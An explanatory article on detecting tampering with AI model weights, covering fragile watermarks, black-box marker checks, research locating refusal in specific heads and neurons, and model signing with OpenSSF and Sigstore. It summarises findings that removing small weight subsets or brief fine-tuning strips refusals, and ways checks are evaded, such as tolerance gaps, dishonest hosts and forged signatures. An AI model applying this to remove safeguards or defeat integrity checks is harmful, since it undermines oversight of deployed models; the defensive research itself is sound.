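# Tamper-Evident AI Models: Detecting Changes to Safety-Critical Weights

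## What it means for a model to show that it was modified

A modern AI model is mostly a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who can write to the file can therefore change what the model does. Tampering means any change to the weights that the party relying on the model did not authorise, and researchers who work on tamper-evident models study how that party could notice such a change. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) define the broader goal as keeping AI systems free from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise their outputs or behaviour. Their definition also covers corrupted training data. A check on the weights is narrower because it can reveal only changes made after someone recorded the weights, so a model that was already corrupt by then will pass.

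A neural network consists of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed nonlinear function and passes the outcome on. Training sets the weights by repeatedly comparing the network's outputs on example data with the desired outputs and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. Nobody writes the final values by hand, and they are hard to interpret. *TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019), an early work on detecting modified networks, contrasts weights with source code, which states what a program will do.

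People change finished models for many ordinary reasons. Fine-tuning trains a model further on new data, for instance to make a general model better at legal questions. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer numbers. It leaves each original weight matrix unchanged and trains a small addition to it, the product of two narrow matrices. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million numbers, but a rank-8 addition to it requires training only 65,536. Quantisation saves memory by storing the weights in fewer bits. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) describes the common 4-bit format, in which the file holds a small integer code for each weight and a scale for each block of weights. The program recovers each weight as approximately scale times code, so almost every weight changes slightly.

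Models also learn to refuse harmful requests during training. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study of public models with their guardrails removed, distinguishes refusal behaviour trained into the weights from filters that sit outside the model. Changing the weights can therefore remove this behaviour, and the modified file looks like any other model file.

### Evidence and resistance

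If someone changes a tamper-evident model, the next person to handle it can tell, just as a torn paper seal shows that a box was opened. A tamper-resistant model is one that is hard to change, or where a change does not achieve its aim. A model can have either property without the other, so one that anybody can modify in an afternoon may still be tamper-evident.

The reference-work entry *Tamper Evidence* defines the term for physical devices as design that makes tampering leave an irreversible physical change that a later audit can observe. It adds that engineers tend to regard "tamper-proof" as only an aspiration. Evidence of tampering is harder to get from model weights, because an edited weight looks like any other number and a copied file shows no wear. Anyone who wants evidence has to prepare before the change, by recording something about the original weights or hiding something in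 them.

Software security has an older device of this kind, the canary. Many attacks on C programs write past the end of a block of memory and overwrite the return address, which determines where the program continues when a function ends. In *StackGuard*, Cowan, Pu and colleagues placed an extra value next to the return address and had the program check it before each return. They named this value after the canaries that miners took underground. An attack that writes past the end of the block overwrites the canary before it reaches the return address, so the program detects the change and stops.

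The canary works only under two conditions, which matter for models too. First, damage to what it protects must also damage the canary. Cowan and colleagues concede that this is true of the sequential overwriting they had in view, but not of every stray write. Second, the attacker must not be able to guess the canary's value, so Cowan and colleagues chose it at random each time the program started. A canary in a model would similarly have to break under the changes that remove refusal, and somebody who knew it should not be able to restore it.

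### The parts of a check

Every check compares the model being checked with a reference. The reference may be a trusted copy of the weights, a hash (a short value computed from the file, which changes when the file changes) or a record of how the original model answered certain inputs. A trustworthy reference is not always available, even to someone who can read the weights. In *Adaptive White-Box Watermarking with Self-Mutual Check Parameters in Deep Neural Networks*, Gao, Yin and colleagues (2023) point out that users of a cloud service have difficulty telling the original model from a tampered copy, and that a device without a connection can hardly compare its model with anything online. This is one reason for using fragile watermarks, which are marks hidden in the weights that are meant to break when the weights change.

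Somebody then has to run the comparison, using either a white-box check, which examines the weights, or a black-box check, which examines only the model's outputs. Customers of an online service usually get only the outputs.

The check also needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. The simplest is to raise one for any difference, which suits a file that should arrive bit for bit as the publisher made it. This rule suits quantised files less well. Liu and Tsai found that honest people who quantise the same weights with the same recipe can get different bytes, because compilers and processors handle floating-point arithmetic differently. A verifier can tolerate such differences, but may then miss tampering. In Liu and Tsai's tests, tampering scattered evenly over up to about 0.2 percent of the weights could be indistinguishable from harmless variation, and the undetectable share grew as the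 verifier allowed for more kinds of build. The statistical test did not detect a targeted edit at all. They recommend fixing the build settings so that exact comparison works again.

The last element is the root of trust, which is the key, device or party that anyone relying on the check must assume is trustworthy. In its glossary, the US standards agency NIST defines hardware and software roots of trust as highly reliable components that perform specific, critical security functions and must be secure by design because other parts of the system inherently trust them. Even a plain hash comparison has a root of trust, since the person who runs it assumes that the published hash is genuine and that the program computing the new hash reports its result accurately.

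### Misses and false alarms

A check can miss tampering, or it can raise a false alarm by reporting tampering when nothing unauthorised happened. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 models have been tampered with, and a check catches 90 percent of those but raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the rest. It will flag 9 of the tampered models and about 50 of the other 990, so roughly 15 percent of its 59 alarms will be correct.

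In general, if *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *r* the share of models that are tampered with, then

share of alarms that are real = *d·r* / (*d·r* + *f*·(1 − *r*)).

When *r* is small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so a better detection rate barely raises the share of alarms that are real. In the example, perfect detection would raise that share from 15 to about 17 percent. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 percent would raise it to nearly 50 percent, and cutting the rate to 0.1 percent would raise it to about 90 percent.

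Real collections are much larger than 1,000. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular, counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on the sharing site Hugging Face on 28 February 2026. If one in a hundred held a tampered model, a check with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would wrongly flag about 26,400 of the others in a single pass. Few organisations could investigate that many. A published detection rate is therefore of little use without the false-alarm rate.

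### Who might change a model, and who runs the check

Four parties matter for the proposed methods. They differ in what they can access and, above all, in whether they can also control the check's result.

Many people who run models on their own machines never download the publisher's file. They download a smaller, quantised copy made by a third-party distributor. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of such copies and found none with enough information for an outsider to rebuild the file exactly. Users can run the check themselves, but they depend on the distributor for something to check against. The publisher's signature covers only the original weights, and a distributor's signature on the quantised file proves who made it, not that it faithfully derives from the original. However, in four repositories, the researchers reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit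 on ordinary PC processors after supplying two details that the model descriptions left out.

A hosting company runs the model and sells access through an API, an interface that accepts queries and returns answers. It may have a financial motive to swap in a smaller or compressed model without telling the customer. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) notes that a customer may ask for the hash of the hosted weights, but a dishonest host can supply a false one because it runs this white-box check itself. A black-box check is better because the customer holds the reference answers and makes the comparison. The answers being tested still come from the host, however, so the check works only if the host cannot tell test queries from normal traffic.

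An attacker may instead gain access to the machine's memory while the model is running. The file on disk stays intact, so a check at loading passes, but *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that this does not guarantee integrity during use. This attacker ordinarily does not control the check, provided that the checking program and its secrets are outside the memory the attacker can write to. The host may be honest and want tampering to be detected.

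Someone who downloads a model and owns the copy has complete control over any tamper check, and can ignore its result or never run it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, observe that downstream users can modify such a model arbitrarily and trivially disable any safety tool outside it. They conclude that practical defences can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. In a sense, changing the model is not tampering while the owner is the only person relying on the copy. It becomes tampering when the owner acts as a distributor and the copy reaches someone who takes it for the original. Between January 2024 and March 2026, 10a Labs identified 3,471 original models on Hugging Face with their guardrails deliberately removed, and 8,164 compressed repackagings of such models. Most of these presumably advertise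 that their guardrails have been removed, so a user who went looking for such a model would learn nothing new from a tamper check.

### From marked images to TamperNN

Fragile watermarks, which are designed to break when something is modified, came from digital media, where they reveal that an image has been edited. In *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking*, Gao, Cheng and Yin (2024) trace how the idea reached neural networks. The first model watermarks appeared in 2017 and were meant to prove ownership, so they had to survive modification. Work on integrity came later. Gao, Cheng and Yin credit its start to He and colleagues, who released a first version of their method in August 2018 and published it at a conference in 2019.

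He and colleagues looked for inputs for which the model's output is unusually sensitive to changes in its weights. If the weights *W* change by a small amount Δ*W*, the output *f* for an input *x* changes by approximately (∂*f*/∂*W*)·Δ*W*, so they searched for inputs that make the derivative large. On the image classifiers they tested, fewer than ten of these inputs detected the changes more than 99 percent of the time.

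*TamperNN*, from March 2019, addresses a harder version of the problem, in which the checker sees only the label that a classifier returns ("this is a 7"), without probabilities. The survey does not discuss this version. Le Merrer and Trédan prepare secret inputs called markers and store the original model's labels for them. Later they send the same inputs to the suspect model, and a single changed label signals tampering. If each marker changes its label with probability *p* after tampering, independently of the others, then *s* markers detect the tampering with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*s*. Reaching 99 percent detection takes 7 queries if *p* = 0.5 but 459 if *p* = 0.01, so the method depends on finding sensitive markers.

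The experiments used small networks that read handwritten digits and compared ordinary test images with three kinds of marker: images of random black and white pixels, ordinary images whose label flips when a little random noise is added to every weight, and images altered just enough to cross the boundary between two labels. After quantisation, compression, fine-tuning or the insertion of an ownership mark, fewer than 2 percent of the ordinary images changed label, while 79 percent of the best markers did so after one form of compression. A trojan, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, was revealed by about 5 percent of ordinary images and 46 percent of random-pixel ones. If markers worked independently, ten would catch the trojan 42 percent of the time with ordinary images and 99.8 percent with random pixels. The second figure is probably too high, since markers of the same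 kind are unlikely to be fully independent.

Very small changes escaped detection. In one test, light compression altered the weights, but accuracy on the test images stayed at 98.49 percent. Slightly stronger compression changed accuracy by 0.02 percentage points, and still no marker revealed the change. A black-box check cannot detect a change to the weights that leaves all the checked answers the same.

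TamperNN treats any modification by someone other than the model's creator or operator as an attack, including quantisation. Some later researchers wanted more tolerance. Gao, Cheng and Yin describe a "semi-fragile" mark from 2024 that is unaffected by light pruning and quantisation but reacts to implanted backdoors. They also note that most work up to then concerned image classifiers.

Le Merrer and Trédan argue that their check, TamperNN, cannot raise a false alarm, because the owner knows the correct label for each marker in advance. The argument holds if the same model always gives the same answer to the same input, but today's language-model services do not guarantee this. Floating-point arithmetic on modern accelerator chips is not deterministic, so an untouched model can produce slightly different numbers from one run to the next. For this reason, *IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for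 auditing these services, measures how far the responses are from those of the claimed model and judges the distances over many requests, rather than requiring exact equality. The checker must then choose a threshold, which makes false alarms possible again.

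## Where refusal sits in the weights: transplant experiments

A tamper check can cover every weight in a model or only the safety-critical weights, the ones that most affect refusals and other safety behaviour when changed. Checking only these weights is faster and lets people adapt the rest of the model without setting off the check, but it works only if someone can identify them.

Most language models are transformers, and each of their layers has two parts. The attention part moves information between the tokens of a text (words or pieces of words), using parallel units called heads. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part then transforms the information at each token separately, using thousands of units called neurons. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to locate refusal in these weights in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*.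 They made Llama 2 chat models comply with most harmful requests by removing about 3 percent of the weights, with a modest loss of general ability.

### Moving weights between models

In *Localizing Safety Alignment* (August 2026), Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari copied weights from a model that refuses into a matching model that mostly does not, and counted how many refusals transferred. The two models in each pair share an architecture, so every weight matrix in one has a counterpart of the same size in the other.

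One pair was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with 28 layers, and RealSafe-R1-7B, its counterpart safety-trained on about 15,000 examples. The other was Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers, and saferlhf_ultra_sft, a safety-tuned Llama. Three of the four benchmarks (TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench) supplied harmful requests. The fourth, OR-Bench, contains harmless requests that safety-trained models tend to refuse by mistake. From each harmful set, Zong and colleagues kept up to 30 requests that the aligned model refused and the unaligned one answered. They then replaced either all the MLP weights or all the attention weights and read every answer themselves.

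| Refusals out of 30 | RealSafe pair, MLP | RealSafe pair, attention | Llama pair, MLP | Llama pair, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwinPrompt | 19 | 5 | 21 | 5 |
| SGXSTest | 17 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| AdvBench | 27 | 10 | 17 | 0 |

In every comparison, transplanting the MLP weights recovered at least 2.7 times as many refusals as transplanting the attention weights. This gap may overstate how much refusal depends on the MLP weights in particular, because the MLP matrices in Llama-3.1-8B hold about four times as many parameters as the attention matrices, so the MLP transplant replaced much more of the model. The MLP weights also recovered more refusals in a larger test on the RealSafe pair, with 61 refusals out of 100 harmful requests, compared with 8 for the attention weights. However, the MLP transplant also caused more unwanted refusals, on 33 of 100 similarly chosen harmless requests, compared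 with 2 for the attention transplant.

To narrow down the location, Zong and colleagues split the MLP weights into blocks of four consecutive layers and transplanted one block at a time. No single block produced many refusals. In the larger test, the model refused 61 of the 100 harmful requests with all seven blocks transplanted, but only 13 with layers 8–11, the best single block, and 11 with layers 20–23. In the Llama pair, no block produced more than 2 refusals out of 30.

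They then built up combinations by adding the block that raised refusals most at each step. The search picked layers 8–11 first for both pairs on all three harmful benchmarks. This agreement is weaker evidence on SGXSTest, where layers 8–11 tied with other blocks, with 3 refusals in the RealSafe pair and none in the Llama pair, and a count of other safe answers broke the tie.

Adding aligned blocks sometimes reduced refusals. On TwinPrompt, the RealSafe hybrid's refusals rose from 7 with one block to 24 with six, then fell to 19 with seven. In the Llama pair, adding the seventh of eight blocks reduced refusals on SGXSTest from 8 to 4. Refusals also declined at some point in five of the six searches, including these two, and in the larger test, where they fell from 64 to 61.

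Some of these declines could be due to chance, because the models' outputs were sampled partly at random. Once all seven blocks are in place, the RealSafe hybrid is the same regardless of the order in which they were added, yet Zong and colleagues report 3, 3 and 6 mistaken refusals out of 30 for it on OR-Bench. Interactions between blocks are still plausible, since each layer works on the output of the layers before it, and a block trained alongside one set of neighbours may behave differently with another.

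Transplant experiments identify which weights can add refusal to a model. Someone designing a tamper check needs to know which weight changes would remove refusal, and those weights may be different.

### The refusal direction, refusal heads and safety neurons

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, searched for individual attention heads and neurons. Their method relies on the residual stream, a vector (a long list of numbers) that a transformer keeps for each token. Every head and neuron adds its own vector to the stream, and later layers take the total as input.

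They wrote 51 pairs of prompts that differ in a single word, such as "bomb" in one and "model" in the other, so that a model typically refuses one and answers the other. For each response *y* they averaged the residual stream at layer *ℓ* over all the tokens of the response, which gives a vector *r_ℓ*(*y*). The refusal direction at that layer is the average difference within the pairs:

*d_ℓ* = average of [*r_ℓ*(response to harmful prompt) − *r_ℓ*(response to harmless prompt)].

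It is a direction in the model's internal activations, the temporary numbers it computes while running, and not a set of weights. To get from the direction to the weights, Chu and colleagues took the average vector *o* that a component adds to the stream while the model responds to a harmful prompt. They then scored the component by how far this vector points along the refusal direction:

*c* = average of (*o* · *d_ℓ*).

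The dot product multiplies the two vectors' matching entries and adds the results. Attention heads with a large positive *c* are refusal heads, and MLP neurons with a large positive *c* are safety neurons. A head adds to the residual stream through a block of the attention output matrix, and a neuron does so through one column of an MLP matrix, so a large positive *c* identifies specific weights that a check could cover.

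A third kind of component, the harmful detection head, needs a different score because it acts on the prompt. Chu and colleagues measured how much more a head attends to the differing word when that word is harmful.

To test the scores, they switched off the top detection heads or safety neurons. The refusal heads then contributed much less to the refusal direction, while switching off the same number of components at random made little difference. They also replaced the detection heads' output on the harmful prompt with their output on the harmless one. In five of six models, this closed between 19.5 and 34.6 percent of the gap in refusal-head activity between the two prompts. In Llama 3 it closed only 0.7 percent, so the signal to refuse probably reaches that model's refusal heads by other routes as well.

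Finally, they doubled the output weights of the top 3 percent of detection and refusal heads and, in some models, multiplied those of the top 1 percent of safety neurons by 1.5. Averaged over the six models, the share of safe answers to adversarial prompts rose from about 43 to about 70 percent. Editing a small part of a model can evidently cause a large change in how often it refuses, which is a good reason to monitor that part.

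A component can affect how a model words its refusals without deciding whether it refuses. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) identified 50 such neurons, out of 350,208, in Qwen3-4B. Disabling them changed the format of the response to 80 percent of 520 harmful prompts but produced almost no harmful answers. Any method that starts by comparing refusing and helpful text could pick up neurons like these.

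### Whether different searches find the same weights

If refusal had a fixed place in the weights, searches with different harmful prompts should find the same weights. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* by running each of four published search methods on ten sets of prompts. For each method, they divided the number of weights (or neurons) that all ten searches selected by the number that at least one selected, so perfect agreement would be 1.

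Agreement scores for three of the methods were mostly between 0.28 and 0.72, though one method scored 0.01 on one model. Li and colleagues could not reproduce the fourth method, which selects whole layers. Agreement dropped further when they left out the weights that also matter for ordinary tasks, falling from 0.48–0.62 to 0.14–0.19 for a method that selects neurons.

Chu and colleagues found more stable results when they repeated their own search on random 80 percent samples of their prompt pairs, with an overlap of 0.72 to 0.91 for safety neurons. But they compared the samples two at a time, and the samples shared most of their prompts, so this was a much easier test than agreement among ten. Someone who used one set of prompts to choose which weights to guard would probably leave out many that they would have chosen with another set.

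### Guarding a subset or guarding everything

The best evidence on tamper checks that cover only some of the weights comes from experiments designed to preserve refusals during fine-tuning. Researchers froze the weights they thought important, so that training could alter only the rest. A check limited to the frozen weights would detect no change in the resulting model, so it would miss any loss of refusals in these experiments.

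Some results suggest that refusal depends on a small subset of the weights. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) isolated a group of components made up of 3.03 percent of the attention heads and 0.79 percent of the neurons. Disabling the group raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.8 to 96.9 percent. When they instead fine-tuned a model for helpfulness without changing the group, the model kept 96.5 percent of its safety.

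Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, also found a range in which freezing works. They located the depth at which restoring a damaged model's original activations brought its refusals back, then froze every layer up to that depth and repeated the fine-tuning. When 5 percent of the training data was harmful, Llama-3.1-8B still refused 74 to 92 percent of harmful requests. A subset check limited to the frozen layers would miss the change to such a model, but the change would have done little damage.

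With more harmful data, the protection disappeared. When 15 percent of the training data was harmful, the refusal rate fell to between 8 and 14 percent. When Lee and colleagues trained on only 100 harmful examples, six models that had refused at least 91 percent of harmful requests refused at most 3 percent, even though the selected layers had not changed. In Llama-3.1-8B, the layer at which original activations restored refusals moved from 15 to 27 or 28, well above the frozen layers. Freezing did make the answers somewhat less harmful as measured by an automatic safety classifier, which rated 23 to 63 percent of OLMo-2-13B's answers unsafe, compared with 89 to 95 percent without freezing.

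Fine-tuning on harmless data can also remove refusals. Wei and colleagues froze the top 67 percent of weights by safety score in a Llama 2 model and fine-tuned the rest on 100 ordinary instructions. Afterwards, 89 percent of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 94 percent when nothing was frozen. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism. If so, no list of safety-critical weights made before fine-tuning can be complete. Chu and colleagues likewise caution that they mapped their components at a single point in time and do not know how further training would reorganise them.

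Checking only a subset of the weights may also prevent fewer false alarms than one would hope. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) searched five models for directions of weight change specific to safety. The directions in which safety training had moved the weights most were important for learning in general. Changes along them increased mathematical skill after training on maths and harmfulness after training on harmful examples. Removing these directions from an update that mixed both kinds of training reduced both harmfulness and mathematical ability. A check limited to these directions would therefore raise false alarms on plenty of legitimate fine-tuning.

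The benefit of concentrating checks on a subset of weights also depends on how the developer trained the model. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, found that safety depended on a small number of heads and designed a training method that spreads it over more of them. *No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) describes a similar method for neurons, which disables the dominant ones during training so that the model has to rebuild refusal from the others. Such training makes a model harder to damage with a small edit, but it also leaves no small set of weights for a check to concentrate on.

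Checking every weight removes the need to locate refusal, because the check detects a change anywhere. The drawbacks are mostly practical. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per weight takes up 16 gigabytes, which a computer can easily read once at loading but not continually while serving users. Authorised fine-tuning and quantisation also trigger the check, so each approved version needs its own reference. The check must also cover any LoRA adapter supplied as a separate file, because it changes the model's behaviour without changing the original weights.

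Whether it makes sense to check only a subset of the weights depends on what the attacker can do. The freezing experiments all involve fine-tuning, which can adjust millions of unguarded weights until refusals disappear. A distributor or dishonest host has time to do this, so a partial check offers little assurance against them. The case for a partial check is stronger against an attacker who can flip only a few bits in a running machine's memory and so cannot retrain the unguarded layers. HASHTAG, one method for detecting such flips, checks only the layers it ranks as most vulnerable.

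## Signed model files: the OpenSSF Model Signing standard

Checking every weight is easiest while a model is still a set of files, because the user's files should be identical to the ones the publisher released. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard for this check called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that it lets a recipient verify who published a model and that nobody has altered it since. Signing adds nothing to the weights, so it works for any kind of model.

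### From a folder of files to one signature

The signing program first computes a hash of every file in the release, often with the SHA-256 hash function. SHA-256 reads a file in blocks of 64 bytes and keeps a running value of 256 bits, which it updates after each block:

*s_i* = *h*(*s_(i−1)*, *m_i*).

Here *m_i* is the current block, *s_(i−1)* is the running value so far, and *h* is a compression function, which *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes as easy to compute but hard to reverse. The value after the last block is the hash.

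Changing one bit of one weight changes the block that contains it, which changes the running value that every later step builds on. On average, about half of the 256 output bits change, however little the weight affects the model's behaviour. The light compression that TamperNN's test inputs did not detect would therefore change the hash. Different files with the same hash must exist, since there are more possible files than hashes, but nobody knows a practical way to find two such files for SHA-256. The probability that an altered file matches the original hash by chance is about 1 in 10^77.

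A published hash is not enough by itself, because someone who can replace a model on a download site can often replace the hash displayed beside it. The signing program therefore creates a manifest that lists the path and hash of every file, and the publisher signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature belongs to this manifest, but only the holder of the private key can produce a valid signature for a different one. The program stores the manifest and signature in a small separate file and leaves the model files unchanged.

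The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry project with contributors from Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft, describes how a user checks a signed model. The checking program confirms that the signature comes from a party the user trusts and reads the expected hashes from the manifest. It then hashes the files on the user's disk, and the model passes only if every hash matches the expected one.

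Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) includes a small demonstration with Granite 3.2 2B, an IBM language model. The signed model passed the signature check. Deleting its configuration file, config.json, then made the check fail, although the weights were intact.

That failure is intentional, because a model's behaviour depends on more than its weights. The configuration file holds settings the program needs to assemble the network, such as the number of layers. The tokenizer files determine how text becomes the numbers that the network receives. With a different tokenizer, the same weights would process different numbers for the same sentence, and a check on the weights alone would not reveal why the answers had changed.

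Red Hat points out that if each file were signed separately, people could combine signed files from different releases, such as new weights with an old tokenizer, and every file would still pass. A single signature over the whole manifest covers the combination of files as well as their contents. The manifest still lists a separate hash for each file, so the program can compute the hashes in parallel, and a user who needs only one of several file formats can check that one alone.

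### Keys, identities and the public log

OMS lets a publisher sign with a bare key pair, a certificate it issues to itself, or a certificate from a company or public certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for who holds a key. In each case the publisher normally keeps the private key for a long time, and a thief who copies it can sign altered models that pass the check.

Sigstore, an open-source signing service, uses login identities instead of long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends this approach as the default for models. The signer logs in with an existing account, or an automated training job presents its own identity. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, then issues a certificate that ties this identity to a newly made key. The certificate lasts about ten minutes, long enough to sign the manifest, and the signer then discards the private key.

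Sigstore also records the signature and certificate in Rekor, a public log from which it cannot remove entries undetected. The signature file contains proof that the entry exists, so users can confirm, even years after the certificate expires, that it was valid when the signer made the signature.

The log also helps publishers detect misuse of their identity. PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, the download page for the OpenSSF signing software, advises signers to watch the log for signatures under their identity that they did not make. A thief who signs in a company's name leaves a public record, but the record helps only if someone checks the log.

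Users have to know which identity to expect, since an attacker can obtain a valid certificate in the attacker's own name. In its instructions for the Granite models, IBM therefore gives the exact email address and login service that the checking program should require. Trusting a Sigstore signature means trusting the login service, Fulcio and the checking software, as well as the publisher.

On 3 December 2026, Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* disclosed a serious flaw in that software. An attacker with a single stolen login token could have forged valid Sigstore signatures indefinitely, instead of for only minutes. Chainguard had reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes for three programming languages, including Python, the same day. The OpenSSF signing software uses Sigstore's Python library, so people who check models with it presumably need the update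 too.

### Who signs models

NVIDIA was the first major distributor to adopt the standard. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF released version 1.0 of the signing software on 4 April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025), and the formal specification followed on 25 June.

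According to NVIDIA's user guide, *Model Signature Verification*, the company's software for running models automatically compares downloaded files with stored checksums, but users have to check the signature themselves. They download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then run the OpenSSF program. Because the certificate also comes from NVIDIA's servers, a first-time user has to trust that those servers are supplying the real one. A user who kept the certificate from an earlier download could notice a substitution.

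The guide's worked example uses Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta trained and NVIDIA distributes. Because NVIDIA signed the files, a successful check shows that NVIDIA published them, but not that they match Meta's release.

IBM also provides signatures for Granite models, but its documentation still labels the feature experimental and warns that changes could break existing uses. In July 2025, OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) described a prototype on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. Kaggle signed each model automatically during upload, under the uploader's identity, and showed visitors the result. Signing this way would take model authors almost no effort and would expose an account that falsely claimed to belong to Meta.

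Automatic signing at upload gives a model a valid signature even if someone changed it after training. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing as early as possible because an insider could alter a model between the end of training and publication. It also suggests signing again at publication, which would show that both steps took place under known identities.

### Hashing large models and the gap before use

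Maruseac and colleagues recommend checking a model every time somebody uses it, but the time this takes becomes a problem for a large model. In the SHA-256 formula above, each running value depends on the previous one, so a computer cannot split one long file among many processors and still get the same hash.

Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs wrote in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (October 2025) that an ordinary processor (CPU) can need several minutes to hash a 100-gigabyte model. Gan and Ghodsi's measurements make this plausible. They found that GPT2-XL, a model with about 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds to hash on a CPU, depending on the hash function. At four bytes per weight and the slowest rate, 100 gigabytes would take almost seven minutes.

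Faster CPU hashing is evidently possible. Spoczynski and Melara also estimate that hashing 10,000 models averaging 50 gigabytes would take 50 to 100 hours, or 36 to 72 seconds per 100 gigabytes. Even that is a noticeable delay for a service that starts new copies of a model whenever demand rises.

Both teams propose hashing on the GPU, the chip with thousands of small processing units that runs most large models. They use a Merkle tree, which divides the data into blocks and hashes each one independently. The program then combines neighbouring hashes in pairs and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. A change to any block changes the root. A 100-gigabyte file split into one-megabyte blocks has 100,000 blocks and about 17 levels above them, so after a legitimate change to one block the program recomputes only about 18 hashes. The root differs from the plain SHA-256 hash of the same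 file, so the signer and user have to agree on the method.

Gan and Ghodsi also tried a lattice hash, which adds up the hashes of the blocks:

*H* = [*h*(1, *M_1*) + *h*(2, *M_2*) + … + *h*(*k*, *M_k*)] mod *q*.

Each *h* produces a list of numbers, and the program adds these lists entry by entry. It hashes each block together with its position because otherwise somebody could rearrange the blocks without changing the total. When one block changes, the program subtracts the old hash from the total and adds the new one.

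The Sentry system checked models up to 269 times faster than its CPU baseline. It can also record a separate hash for each layer, which shows whether fine-tuning changed layers that were meant to stay frozen. However, the freezing experiments showed that a model can lose its refusals even when those layers are unchanged.

Speed also affects security. Usually, the CPU hashes the files and the program then loads the weights into the GPU's memory. Someone who can write to the disk or memory between these steps can alter a model that has already passed the check. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Spoczynski and Melara add that when checks are slow, operators are tempted to reuse a stored result, which widens the gap because the weights may change while that result still counts as valid.

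The Coalition for Secure AI advises checking immediately before loading, which shortens the gap. Sentry hashes the weights after they arrive in GPU memory, so it checks the copy that the GPU will use. This also suits systems that move data straight from storage to the GPU. However, Gan and Ghodsi consider only tampering before the weights reach GPU memory, and they assume that the user's own machine is secure. Detecting later changes requires checks that continue while the model runs, such as SILK.

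### Attestation for hosted models

Faster hashing does not help customers of a hosted model, who still depend on the host to report the hash honestly.

Hardware attestation gives the customer evidence that is hard for the host to fake. The processor runs a program in an isolated area that even the host's operating system should be unable to alter. The chip hashes the program as it loads and signs the result with a key built into the hardware. If the program also hashes the model's weights, the signed statement can cover both hashes. The customer checks the chip's signature, confirms that the program is one that reports the weights' hash correctly, and compares that hash with the publisher's. The customer then has to trust the chip's maker instead of the host.

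Intel's version of this technology, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), isolates a whole virtual machine on the CPU. Large models mostly run on GPUs, so the protected area also has to include the GPU and its connection to the CPU. Spoczynski and Melara designed their system around TDX Connect, an extension for this purpose. They list faster hashing as available on current hardware, but hardware attestation and a tamper-proof check only as future capabilities under TDX Connect. Their design also assumes that the GPU's computing units are trustworthy. They name possible attacks, including compromising the firmware and extracting the keys that sign the statements.

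The Weight Custody Manifest, a September 2026 standard from the company OPAQUE, applies attestation to a related problem, running a provider's confidential weights on a customer's machines. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* explains that the serving program must prove its identity before it gets access to the weights. This mainly protects the provider, although a customer could use similar evidence to find out which program handles its requests. There is still little evidence that the scheme works. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the public demonstration used synthetic attestation data instead of statements from real chips.

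### What a valid signature leaves open

Signed manifests are very good at detecting altered files. In *BADENGRAM*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) inserted a hidden harmful behaviour into a copy of a large open-weight model and checked both versions against a signed manifest. The original passed, and their checker rejected the altered copy and identified exactly the six weight arrays they had changed. They caution that their method assumes a trustworthy signer. It does not detect a model that was malicious when the publisher signed it, a compromise of the systems that build or sign the model, or a change made in memory after the check.

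Nesbitt (2026) argues in *Signing is for the bad days* that, for ordinary software, signing tools add evidence that the file was the right one to begin with, which a stored hash lacks. A model's signature gives evidence of who released it, but not of whether it refuses harmful requests. A distributor that removes a model's refusals can validly sign the result under its own name.

An attacker who gets into a publisher's systems can release malicious software with valid signed statements of origin. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes the December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, which publishes widely used computer-vision software. The first malicious versions came out of the project's own release process and had valid statements. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a stolen access token, and those versions had none. Anyone who required a statement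 would have rejected the later batch but accepted the first. The statements still helped investigators tell the two batches apart after the attack.

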